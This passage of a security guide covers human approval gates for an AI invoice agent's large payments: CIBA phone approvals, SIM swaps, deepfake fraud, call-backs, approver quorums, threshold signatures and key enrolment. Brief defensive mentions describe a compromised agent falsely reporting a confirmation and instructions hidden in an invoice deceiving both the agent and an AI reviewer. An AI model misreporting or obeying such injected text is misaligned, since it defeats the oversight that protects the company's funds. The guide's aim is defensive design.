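| App on the director's phone | Not unless the laptop can register another phone | Yes, if the administrator can register another phone |
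| Call to a number on file | Not unless the laptop can change the number | Yes, if the number comes from the staff directory |

The second channel also needs to be one the agent can't use to approve its own request. An invoice agent often has access to the company's mailbox and chat for its work, so it could open an emailed approval link or post its own reply. NIST doesn't allow email for out-of-band authentication.

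### How CIBA sends a request to the approver's phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for a service to ask for someone's approval on that person's own device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) wrote the specification, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, for settings such as bank counters, call centers and shop tills. In those places the customer doesn't control the device that starts the request, and neither does a director whose agent works in the background.

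For the $500,000 payment, the exchange runs like this:

1. The application that runs the agent sends a request to the company's login server.
2. The server checks the application's own credentials and immediately returns a reference number and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts the director's phone. The director logs in there, reads the request and decides.
4. Meanwhile the application asks for the result every few seconds, or waits for the server to notify it.
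5. If the director approves, the application receives an access token, which it presents to the payment service. If the director refuses, it receives the error `access_denied`.

The first message might look like this (simplified, with invented values):

```
POST /bc-authorize
  login_hint = finance-director
  scope = openid payments
  binding_message = INV-2207
  authorization_details = [{ "type": "payment",
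    "amount": "500000.00", "currency": "USD",
    "supplier": "Harlow Components",
    "account": "4471009833" }]
```

The application writes all of this, including the text the director reads. Fernandez and colleagues intended the `binding_message` to appear on two screens at once, so that a customer at a till could check that the phone and the till showed the same code. A director whose agent is working elsewhere sees only one screen and so can't make that comparison.

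The `authorization_details` field comes from rich authorization requests, the OAuth extension that ties a token to a specific action. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* explains how the login company combines this extension with CIBA. The server sends the details to the director's phone and later puts them in the token. If the payment service checks every payment against the token, a compromised application can't get approval for $500 and then spend $500,000. The application can still write a reassuring `binding_message` that appears above the true details, so the phone should make the details more prominent than the message.

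The details are optional, and leaving them out removes most of the protection. In Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the sample code for a trading agent sends the user a short question written by the developer's program and requests a general permission called `example:trade`. A token with only that permission doesn't record which trade the user approved. Auth0's payment example includes the details but masks all but the last four digits of the account number, so the token would match any account with the same ending.

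Giving the approver more time to respond can also weaken the second channel. An Auth0 request expires after five minutes by default, and an operator can extend this to 72 hours. But requests that last longer than five minutes go by email, if the operator has enabled it, instead of to the phone app. Auth0 recommends the app because email is more open to phishing. The director still has to log in after opening the emailed link, but may do so on the compromised laptop. Someone used to approval links in email is also easier to lure to a relay page.

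### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a design that uses CIBA for AI agents, as reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026). IBM's agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs approval. If it does, Auth0 sends a CIBA request to the responsible person, who reads it and touches a YubiKey to approve. Auth0 then returns the result and the agent continues.

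Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting who co-wrote Yubico's description of the design, gives the example "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X." This request names the vendor but not the account. If a thief had already changed the vendor's bank details, the director would approve an accurate request and send the money to the thief. An operator who adopts the design should include the full account number in the request.

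Kaul also argues that the touch gives clear proof that a specific, verified person authorized the action. The touch covers the payment only if the key signed the payment details, and Kaul doesn't mention such a signature. If the key only logs the director in, an auditor has to trust Auth0's server and its records to link the director to the payment.

The design moves the decision away from the agent's computer, which is an improvement over a button in the agent's own window. But the agent's application still receives the token and supplies the description.

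### SIM swaps and telephone codes

In a SIM swap, a thief persuades or bribes a phone company employee to move the victim's number to the thief's SIM card. The thief's phone then receives the victim's texts and calls. Transferring the number to another phone company has the same effect. The victim's phone loses service, but the victim may mistake this for a network fault while the thief uses a texted code to approve a payment.

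NIST still permits codes by text or voice call, but as a restricted method. A service that uses them must offer every user an alternative and treat a change to the registered number as the addition of a new credential. Before sending a code, it should check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or number transfer. An earlier draft of the guidance, quoted by SecurityWeek, described text-message codes as deprecated and warned that later versions might not allow them.

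A phone app that holds its own key avoids the problem because the login server checks the key instead of the phone number. This protection fails if the thief can install the app on another phone and activate it with a texted code.

### Repeated prompts

A thief who has the director's password can trigger repeated login prompts on the director's phone until the director accepts one to stop the interruptions. Authsignal gives the example of the Uber breach, in which the intruder went on to enter Uber's cloud systems and announced the breach in the company's internal chat.

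A thief can also succeed with a single extra prompt if it arrives at the right moment. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) describes a "concurrency attack", in which the thief logs in just after the real user, who is expecting a prompt and may approve the wrong one. The study tested the remedy that NIST no longer accepts, in which the user approves a login only if the codes on the two screens match. Its 65 participants each completed 24 logins, some genuine and some fraudulent. They approved more than 95% of the genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character codes.

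Number matching makes the user type the login page's number into the phone instead of comparing it. A director who hasn't tried to log in has no number to type, so tapping at random to stop the prompts no longer helps the thief. Jubur and colleagues didn't test this version. It fails if the thief phones the director, pretends to be from IT and dictates the number. Authsignal argues that number matching alone wouldn't have protected Uber.

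When an agent starts the request, the number would appear on the agent's computer, where the director isn't looking. The agent could forward the number by chat, but a compromised agent could just as easily forward one for a fraudulent payment. A gate could instead make the director type several digits of the account number from the company's own supplier record. The director would then have to compare the request with a source outside it, although none of these studies tested this method.

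Rate limits are simpler. NIST recommends that services limit how many prompts they send after the last successful login. An approval gate should also stop an agent from resubmitting a payment the director has just refused. Limits also reduce fatigue from routine requests. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 users of the login product Duo, found that prompts took about eight seconds on average, but repeated daily prompts were a common complaint. The most common failure was a prompt timing out, and the study suggests retrying through other channels. For large payments, that would be a mistake if one of the other channels were weaker, because a thief could cause a timeout and wait for the retry by text message.

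### The Arup fraud

Sometimes the thief contacts the approver directly, pretending to be a colleague. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the design firm Arup joined a video meeting with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee put aside initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. Police said everyone else in the meeting was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). No AI agent took part, and the thieves did not need the employee's credentials.

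The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, gives the fullest official account of the Arup fraud, though it doesn't name the company. The thieves first sent an email in the officer's name about confidential transactions. Police believe they then prerecorded the meeting using public video and audio of the officer. Because the meeting was a recording, the employee never had a real exchange with anyone in it. The thieves made an excuse to end the meeting and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

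The thieves had started all three channels, the email, the meeting and the messages. They didn't need to break into a second channel because the employee accepted the one they offered. In May 2024 another company in Hong Kong lost nearly HK$4 million in a similar way, after a WhatsApp message led to a video call of almost 30 minutes.

### How well people detect cloned voices and faces

Asking the fake financial officer a question might have exposed the recording used in the Arup fraud. Thieves can now swap faces and voices during a live call and answer questions, so an employee would have to recognize the fake by its sound or appearance.

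*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this situation. The researchers used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices from two short recordings each. Then 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely said so for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just giving that answer every time.

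Other experiments asked people directly whether a recording was real. Barrington and colleagues asked this of a separate group of 300 listeners. Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgments through an online game with fakes from 138 systems. For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people, and *DF26* (2026) showed recent fakes to student volunteers.

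| Experiment | Participants | Recordings | Fakes recognized | Real ones recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voices | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Voices | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | Videos | 72% | 79% |
| *DF26* | About 118 | Videos | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The differences between the rows partly reflect the quality of the fakes. Müller and Choong's participants recognized only 61.3% of the fake voices from commercial services, which a thief can easily buy. The students in *DF26* recognized 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, but barely half of those in the new one, even though they could watch each video up to ten times, which isn't possible in a live meeting.

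Confidence doesn't help much either. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people felt as sure about deepfakes as about real videos, although they were wrong about the deepfakes more often. Müller and Choong found that accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1% since a similar experiment in 2021, while accuracy on fakes had hardly changed. An employee who relies on instinct may therefore refuse the real financial officer and still obey an impostor.

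These experiments used recordings, mostly of strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, which could protect a director's close colleagues more than an employee in a distant office. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a speaker was a named person and still accepted over a quarter of the fakes. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) found that 22 people did worse than chance on clips from scam calls, and notes that real victims also face emotional and financial pressure, which may make matters worse.

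There is less evidence on detecting live fakes, and it concerns software. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested automated checks in which a person has to perform movements, using recordings of six volunteers in 36 genuine sessions and 72 with real-time face swaps. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) identified live fakes from eye movements with 82.5% accuracy. That could justify an on-screen warning, but it's too low for a system that decides whether to release $500,000. Software also isn't reliably better than people. In an experiment described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 1,900 people outperformed the algorithms on video.

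### Why calling back works

A call-back can stop a thief however convincing the fake is. A thief who calls an employee chooses the voice, the face and the displayed number. But if the employee hangs up and dials a number the company already had, the phone network connects the call to whoever holds that number. Even a perfect copy of the financial officer's voice is then useless unless the thief can also answer that phone.

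Staff discovered the Arup fraud when they contacted headquarters, according to the Macao SAR Government. Contacting headquarters before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have prevented the loss. Hong Kong's police similarly advise the public to verify by phone when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording.

For the $500,000 invoice, the director should call the supplier and ask an employee there to read out the account number. Asking "did you send us an invoice?" isn't enough, because the supplier may have sent a genuine one that the thief altered on the way. If the director reads the number out instead, a busy clerk may say "yes" without checking.

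A call-back fails if the thief controls the number that the director calls. The simplest method is to print a false number on the invoice and hope the director uses it. A thief who can edit the supplier database can change the number there a week before sending the invoice. The company should keep call-back numbers where neither the agent nor the people who process invoices can change them, and confirm any new number by calling the old one. Even when the number is correct, a thief can divert the call through a SIM swap or call forwarding and answer it with a cloned voice.

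The person who answers may also be wrong. If the thief has broken into the supplier's systems, a clerk could read out the false account number from a record the thief has changed. The clerk might also be working with the thief. A second contact at the supplier would help, provided that person checks a different record.

Sometimes nobody makes the call. The Arup thieves described the transactions as confidential, which gives an employee a reason not to ask around, and few people want to tell a senior executive that they need to check. A company can remove that pressure by requiring a call-back for every new or changed account, whoever makes the request. The gate should then hold the payment until someone records the result. The agent can't be the one to record it, even if it can make phone calls, because a compromised agent could report a confirmation it never received. A dishonest employee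 could do the same, so for large payments someone other than the requester should make the call.

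## Requiring several approvers

If the finance director alone can release the $500,000, a thief has to rob, deceive, bribe or threaten only one person, so companies often require more than one approval for large sums. A quorum is a rule that at least m of n named approvers must agree, written "m-of-n". Under a 2-of-3 rule, the payment goes out once any two of the finance director, the treasurer and the chief accountant approve it. One stolen security key is then not enough to release the payment, and one approver can be on holiday without blocking it.

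### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose a thief has the same probability p of controlling any given approver during an attack, and that controlling one makes it no easier to control another. The thief succeeds with at least m of the n approvers, so the probability of success is:

```
P = sum from k=m to n of  C(n,k) · p^k · (1-p)^(n-k)
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k approvers from n. With p at 5%, a thief facing a 2-of-3 rule can control exactly two approvers in three ways, each with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or all three with probability 0.05³. The total is about 0.73%, compared with 5% for a single approver. A 3-of-5 rule lowers it to about 0.12%.

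Adding approvers without requiring more approvals increases the risk. If a company with a 2-of-3 rule adds two deputies but still requires only two approvals, the risk triples to about 2.3%. If it lets either of two people approve alone, the risk is 9.75%, nearly double that of having one approver.

The assumption of independence is optimistic. A thief who has taken over the treasurer's mailbox can write to the finance director as a trusted colleague. Suppose both must approve, and a thief normally has a 5% chance of deceiving each of them. If control of the treasurer's mailbox raises the chance of deceiving the director to 30%, a thief who starts with the treasurer succeeds 1.5% of the time instead of 0.25%.

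### Common-cause failure

A single event can defeat several approvers or defences at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Aerossurance's *Identical Error Paradox in Aviation Maintenance* gives the example of a technician who installs two identical flight control computers and connects both wrongly. The second computer protects against a broken part but not against the technician's mistake.

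Approvers can share a model of security key, an IT administrator who can reset all their logins, or a web page that describes the payment, as Bybit's three executives did. Let c be the probability that a shared failure of this kind gives the thief the whole quorum. The total risk is then:

```
total = c + (1-c) · P
```

The table uses c = 1%. Its last column shows how often the payment would have to wait if each approver were independently unreachable 10% of the time.

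| Rule | Risk without shared failures | Total risk | Payment has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 5.95% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |

Shared failures make up more than half of the total risk under the 2-of-3 rule and about nine tenths under the 3-of-5 rule. Adding approvers alone cannot bring the total below 1%. If a company keeps its 2-of-3 rule but cuts c to 0.2%, for example by removing the administrator's power to reset every login, its total risk is about 0.92%, which is lower than under the 3-of-5 rule with the original c.

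Few companies should choose 2-of-2 for urgent payments, because both people have to be reachable, which happens only 81% of the time (last column). The larger quorums tolerate absences better, but shared causes matter here too. If a login outage or a public holiday makes everyone unreachable 2% of the time, the 3-of-5 rule stalls 2.8% of the time instead of 0.86%. The 3-of-5 rule also requires three people to review every request, and each of them can develop approval fatigue.

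The 5%, 1% and 10% figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. The calculation is useful for comparing rules and finding which assumption matters most, but it can't predict how often thieves will succeed at a particular company.

### Separate signatures

The simplest way to enforce a quorum is to collect a separate signature from each approver. The payment service sends every approver a challenge that covers the same payment, and each signs with a passkey. The service checks the signatures against its list of approvers and pays when it has enough valid signatures.

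The service has to check that each approval comes from a different person. If the director has registered two security keys, one of them as a backup, a program that only counts signatures could treat one from each key as two approvals. The service also has to check that all the signatures cover the same payment, because otherwise a thief could combine the director's approval of one invoice with the treasurer's approval of another.

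Separate signatures leave good evidence. An auditor can check the director's and the treasurer's signatures without trusting the payment service. But the rule requiring both is only a setting in the service's software. Someone who can change the list of approvers, or reduce the required number of signatures from two to one, can bypass the quorum.

### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, each approver holds a share of a key, and at least m of them must take part to produce a single signature. Whoever checks the signature needs only one public key and doesn't have to count approvals. This suits a blockchain or an older banking system that accepts only one signature per payment.

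The method depends on a way of splitting a secret called Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to use it. Someone draws a straight line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as:

```
f(x) = 7 + 5x
f(1) = 12,  f(2) = 17,  f(3) = 22
```

The director gets 12, the treasurer 17 and the chief accountant 22. Two points determine a line, so any two people can find the line's value at zero, which is the secret. The director and the chief accountant, for instance, multiply their shares by 3/2 and -1/2 and add the results: 18 - 11 = 7. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and to require three people, they use a curve of degree two instead of a line.

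If the approvers combined their shares on one computer, a thief with access to that computer could copy the key. FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold), a protocol that Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) set out in RFC 9591, lets approvers sign without combining the shares. A program called the coordinator chooses the signers and passes messages between them. For the $500,000 payment, it might choose the director and the chief accountant.

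In round one, each signer's device generates two secret nonces. It keeps the nonces and sends the coordinator two commitments, which are public values computed from the nonces but don't reveal them.

In round two, the coordinator sends both signers the payment and the full list of commitments. Each device checks that its own commitments are on the list, and should check that the payment is one its owner intends to sign. It then computes a signature share:

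```
z_i = d_i + e_i·ρ_i + λ_i·s_i·h
```

The nonces are d_i and e_i, and s_i is the signer's share of the key. The multiplier λ_i is the 3/2 or -1/2 from the example. The number h is a hash of the payment, the group's public key and the combined commitments. Another hash, ρ_i, ties the signature share to this payment and this list of commitments, which protects against a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.

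The coordinator adds the signature shares. The terms λ_i·s_i add up to the full secret key, so the sum is a valid signature under the group's public key, although no device had the whole key while signing. Each device must then delete its nonces, because if it used them twice, other participants could work out its key share, much as a thief can calculate an ECDSA key from a leaked *k*.

An attacker who controls the coordinator and m-1 of the signers still can't forge a signature. But the coordinator chooses the message, so it can send honest signers a fraudulent payment to sign. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that signers check what they are signing. Splitting the key would not have helped Bybit's executives, who would have seen the same false page and used their shares of the key to sign.

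A signer can also block the process by sending an invalid share or none at all. The coordinator can identify whoever sent an invalid share and start again with a different signer. If a signer doesn't respond, the surrounding software has to detect it.

Key generation needs care too. One option is a trusted dealer, a computer that creates the whole key, distributes the shares and must then delete everything. A thief who controls the dealer can get the key without needing the quorum. The alternative is distributed key generation, in which the participants create their shares together.

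### Who signed

A FROST signature looks exactly like a signature by one person. Someone who has only the payment, the signature and the public key can't tell whether the director took part, or even whether the company uses a quorum. The coordinator can log which signers it selected, but an auditor then has to trust that log.

| | Separate signatures | FROST |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces the quorum | Software that counts valid signatures | The division of the key |
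| What an outside auditor can see | Which approvers' keys signed | Only that enough shareholders took part |
| What approvers need | Ordinary passkeys | Devices with FROST software |
| Effect of one stolen key or share | One false approval | One false signature share |

Hiding the signers' names can help when criminals could use published names to choose whom to threaten. But for a company's own payments, the names are valuable evidence after a fraud, and WebAuthn cannot request a FROST share from a passkey, so separate signatures are the better choice for the $500,000 payment. If the bank accepts only one key, the company can combine the two methods. Each device then contributes its FROST share only after its owner has approved the payment with a passkey.

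### Whether two people are more honest than one

The quorum arithmetic treats approvers as separate targets, but in a bribery attempt two approvers can talk to each other and may both profit. Many organizations nevertheless rely on the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision, to protect against corruption.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the principle with 192 people in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant in the role of briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experiment tripled before passing them to an official. The official could refuse, take the money and do nothing, or take it and do the briber a favor. The favor gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders.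 The instructions did not mention corruption.

Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice won automatically, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, the rate rose to 47% when each received the full tripled bribe and to 42% when they had to share it. If two officials had decided independently, each agreeing a quarter of the time, the rate would have been about 6%.

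Discussion between the two officials appears to explain the difference. When they started out disagreeing, the corrupt one prevailed in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with shared ones, although the honest one could have prevented this by holding out. Of the 132 statements Schikora read in the chat messages, about 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 39% argued for cooperating with the briber to keep receiving money.

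By contrast, adding a second person on the briber's side reduced bribery in an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch when participants played repeatedly, though it made no difference when they played once. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) explains that the two bribers couldn't communicate and both had to agree before they could pay a bribe.

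These two studies differ in more than communication, so Horten tested communication directly with 177 participants. A bribe could succeed only if both officials accepted it, and about half of the groups could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |

Without chat, the officials behaved almost exactly as the quorum formula predicts, which is that two officials who each accept half the time will both accept 25% of the time. Chat hardly changed how often individuals accepted, but it made the two decisions agree. The study was a student's seminar project that paid participants in snacks, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it offers a plausible explanation for the conflict between the larger studies.

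*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined a much larger body of work, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in experiments where participants could cheat together. It also found that group members' behavior was correlated when they interacted repeatedly. Dishonesty was higher when more money was at stake, which is discouraging for a $500,000 payment, but it was lower in field studies than in laboratories.

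None of the bribery experiments reproduces an approver's real situation. Schikora's participants earned at most €25 plus a small attendance fee, stayed anonymous and faced no risk of prison. An accountant could lose their career, and might also fear that the second approver would report the offer. The experiments show that a veto can offer little protection if its holder can be talked out of using it. They don't weaken the case for using a quorum to protect against stolen credentials, since a thief with only the director's key still needs another approver.

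### Whether two people are more careful than one

An honest second approver may still add little if each approver assumes the other has checked. People make less effort when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* tested this in two experiments in which people checked an automated system for failures while doing other tasks.

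*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports that people who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only their joint result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

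Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find trains on the wrong route.

Hospitals have the longest experience of double-checking, and many require two nurses to verify a dangerous drug. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a classic study found 2.12 medication errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a reduction of 29%. The reduction would have been 90% if the second nurse had independently caught nine errors out of ten. A later systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence to conclude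 that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it compared hadn't established whether the nurses checked independently.

Records of two approvals don't show whether the approvers checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a documented double-check may be anything from an independent verification to one nurse confirming what the other has just said. Two signatures on a payment are ambiguous in the same way.

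An approval gate can make independent checks more likely. It can hide each approver's decision until all have answered, so the treasurer doesn't learn that the director has already said yes. It can also give them different tasks, so that one compares the account number with the supplier's record and the other calls the supplier. The company can insert an occasional false invoice as a test and tell each approver privately whether they caught it. Individual feedback of this kind restored people's performance in the monitoring experiments, although nobody in them was approving payments.

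### Multi-party approval in practice

Large cloud providers already offer tools that require more than one person to approve administrative actions. Companies that use Google Workspace, Google's office software, can require a second senior administrator to approve sensitive changes, such as weakening the login rules. In 2025, AWS introduced a service that lets a company name an approval team and decide how many members must agree to certain operations. It was first used to let companies recover protected backups even when an attacker has locked them out of the account that owns the backups.

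These products protect a fixed list of administrative operations, so they don't automatically cover an invoice agent's payments. Their approvers can also share a weakness, even when the quorum is well designed. For example, AWS approvers log in through the same identity service, and an attacker who controls that service may be able to impersonate several of them.

AI companies use two-person rules to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its access system could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 measures.

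Requiring several approvers stops one dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's login, from getting access to a model's weights through the normal procedure. But the servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights without approval, so an attacker who takes over one of them doesn't need approval either. AI companies therefore need other controls, such as Anthropic's limits on how much data can leave its systems.

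The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organization using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate verification is consistent with the evidence from the rail experiment. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so the rule does not cover some of the most consequential uses.

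The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments to the act in June 2026 (Raposo (2026), *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The resulting Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but left the human oversight requirements unchanged, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The act takes full effect in 2028 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), timeline updated in October 2026). An agent that pays invoices isn't a biometric system, so its operator has no duty under this rule to use two approvers.

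### Keeping approvers independent

The person who requests an action shouldn't also be one of its approvers, but with AI agents the requester isn't always obvious. If the treasurer tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, the records show an agent's request and a human approval, even though only one person was involved. The gate should therefore treat whoever instructed the agent as the requester. GitHub adopted this rule for its coding agent in 2025, so when a project requires a review, the developer who gave the agent the task can't provide it.

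The people who maintain supplier records and those who administer the gate should not be approvers either. An administrator who is also an approver can give one genuine approval and then use administrator powers to obtain another. A small company that lacks the staff to separate all these roles could ask an outside accountant to be the second approver for its few large payments.

Approvers' equipment should differ as well. If everyone uses the same type of company laptop under the same management system, an attacker who controls that system controls every laptop. Google's engineers described this weakness in their 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. Their remedy was to require a further approval from a tightly secured phone, so that taking over the workstations would not be enough.

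For the $500,000 payment, the director might approve on a phone and the treasurer on a hardware device with its own screen, using keys from different makers. The two displays should also run software written by different teams. If both only show text prepared by one server, an attacker who controls that server can deceive both approvers. Using different devices means the company has to maintain more kinds of equipment, and a thief can gain the first approval through a flaw in either device.

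Separate equipment does not protect against collusion. A company can make collusion harder by choosing approvers from departments that don't share a manager or a bonus, and by rotating the pairs regularly. Leib and colleagues' finding about repeated interactions supports rotation, although it comes from experiments, not finance departments.

Selecting approvers at random helps more. Suppose a company has ten trained approvers, two of whom are corrupt, and the gate picks two at random for each payment. There are 45 possible pairs, so it picks the corrupt pair about 2% of the time. An outsider also doesn't know in advance whom to bribe or threaten. The protection disappears if the corrupt pair can cancel and resubmit the payment until the gate picks them, so the gate has to keep the same approvers for a resubmitted payment. If one of those approvers is away, the gate should choose the replacement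 at random too.

### Whether an AI reviewer can count as an approver

One argument for giving an AI model one of the three places in a 2-of-3 quorum is that it could read every invoice at any hour without getting tired. Another is that, in Anthropic's test, an automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Suppose it did, and that the model failed to object to 11% of fraudulent payments, as the check did with dangerous commands. Using the earlier 5% for each person and again assuming independence, a thief would succeed about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.73% for three human approvers. The model makes the quorum weaker because one corrupted person plus one mistake by the model is enough.

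The risk falls to about 0.08% if two of three people must approve a payment and the model can veto it but not approve it. A thief who takes over the model can then block payments but can't release any. The company will need a way to override mistaken vetoes, and an override should require more people than an ordinary payment does, such as all three.

These figures are too favorable if the AI reviewer shares weaknesses with the agent. If both run on the same underlying model, instructions hidden in an invoice may deceive both. Using a model from another developer reduces the overlap, and so does giving the reviewer only the payment details and the company's own supplier record. Whoever runs the reviewer's server also controls its signing key. Its signature is evidence that the software approved the payment, but not that a second person did. The EU rule for biometric identification requires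 two "natural persons", so a model can't count as either one.

An AI reviewer may also make the human approvers less careful. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others saw boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that, at the five points used to compare the groups, students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects and those working alone found 4.2.

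The students worked for only about 90 minutes and knew that someone was watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers said they expected a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts. The gate can avoid some of this by running the AI review after the approvers have decided, so that they can't rely on its verdict. If the review flags the payment, the gate can hold the payment and show the approvers why.

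## Enrolment, recovery, rule changes and the signing service

A 2-of-3 quorum gives no protection if a thief can register two of the three keys. The gate would receive two valid signatures over the $500,000 payment and release it, although no real approver had taken part. A gate is only as strong as the easiest way to get an approval accepted, and a genuine signature is just one way. A thief could also:

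- register a new key in an approver's name
- have the company replace a key that the approver has supposedly lost
- log in by a weaker method that the gate accepts as a fallback
- use credentials kept for emergencies
- edit the list of approvers or lower the number required
- take control of the signing service, the software that holds keys and signs or executes actions once it believes they are approved

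Under the earlier assumptions, a thief defeats a 2-of-3 quorum 0.73% of the time. If the same thief also has a separate 3% chance of persuading a help desk to replace two keys, the total chance of success is about 3.7%. Adding more approvers would do little to reduce the help-desk risk.

### Registering a new key

When a new treasurer joins the company, an administrator typically emails them a link. The treasurer opens it and creates a passkey, and the gate stores the public key next to the treasurer's name. From then on, the gate treats every signature from that key as the treasurer's. But the gate can't verify who opened the link, so a thief who reads the treasurer's email can open it first and register their own key under the treasurer's name.

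A stolen session can lead to the same result. Many websites let a logged-in user add a passkey on a settings page. If the approval application does too, a thief who has a copy of the director's session for even ten minutes can add their own key. That key keeps working after the session expires and the director changes the password.

The first problem calls for identity proofing, which means establishing who a person is before giving them a credential. For someone who will approve large payments, the simplest form is a meeting. A colleague who doesn't administer the gate checks the treasurer's identity document against the personnel record, hands over a security key the company bought, and watches the treasurer register it. A video call is a poor substitute because thieves can swap faces live. To stop someone with a stolen session from adding a key, the gate should require a signature from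 an existing key before it accepts a new one.

Proofing doesn't help if the personnel record is false. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a research paper on the website of Japan's financial regulator, cites the analysis company Chainalysis on state-backed groups that place their own IT workers inside cryptocurrency firms to gain privileged access. Such a worker could register a key in person using documents the company had already accepted. A company can reduce this risk by not making new employees approvers, but it still needs the quorum.

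A waiting period gives the real approvers time to notice a false registration. The gate might let a new key approve small payments immediately but nothing above $10,000 for five working days, and notify every approver on the first day. If three approvers each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking the notice, all three overlook it 2.7% of the time. A thief who controls the company's mail server can delete all three notices, so the gate should also show the new key inside the approval application whenever someone opens a request.

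### Replacing a lost key

When employees lose their security keys, the company has to let them back in. In a common arrangement, the employee phones the help desk and answers a few questions. The help desk then removes the old key and sends a link for registering a new one. A thief can make the same call to try to register their own key.

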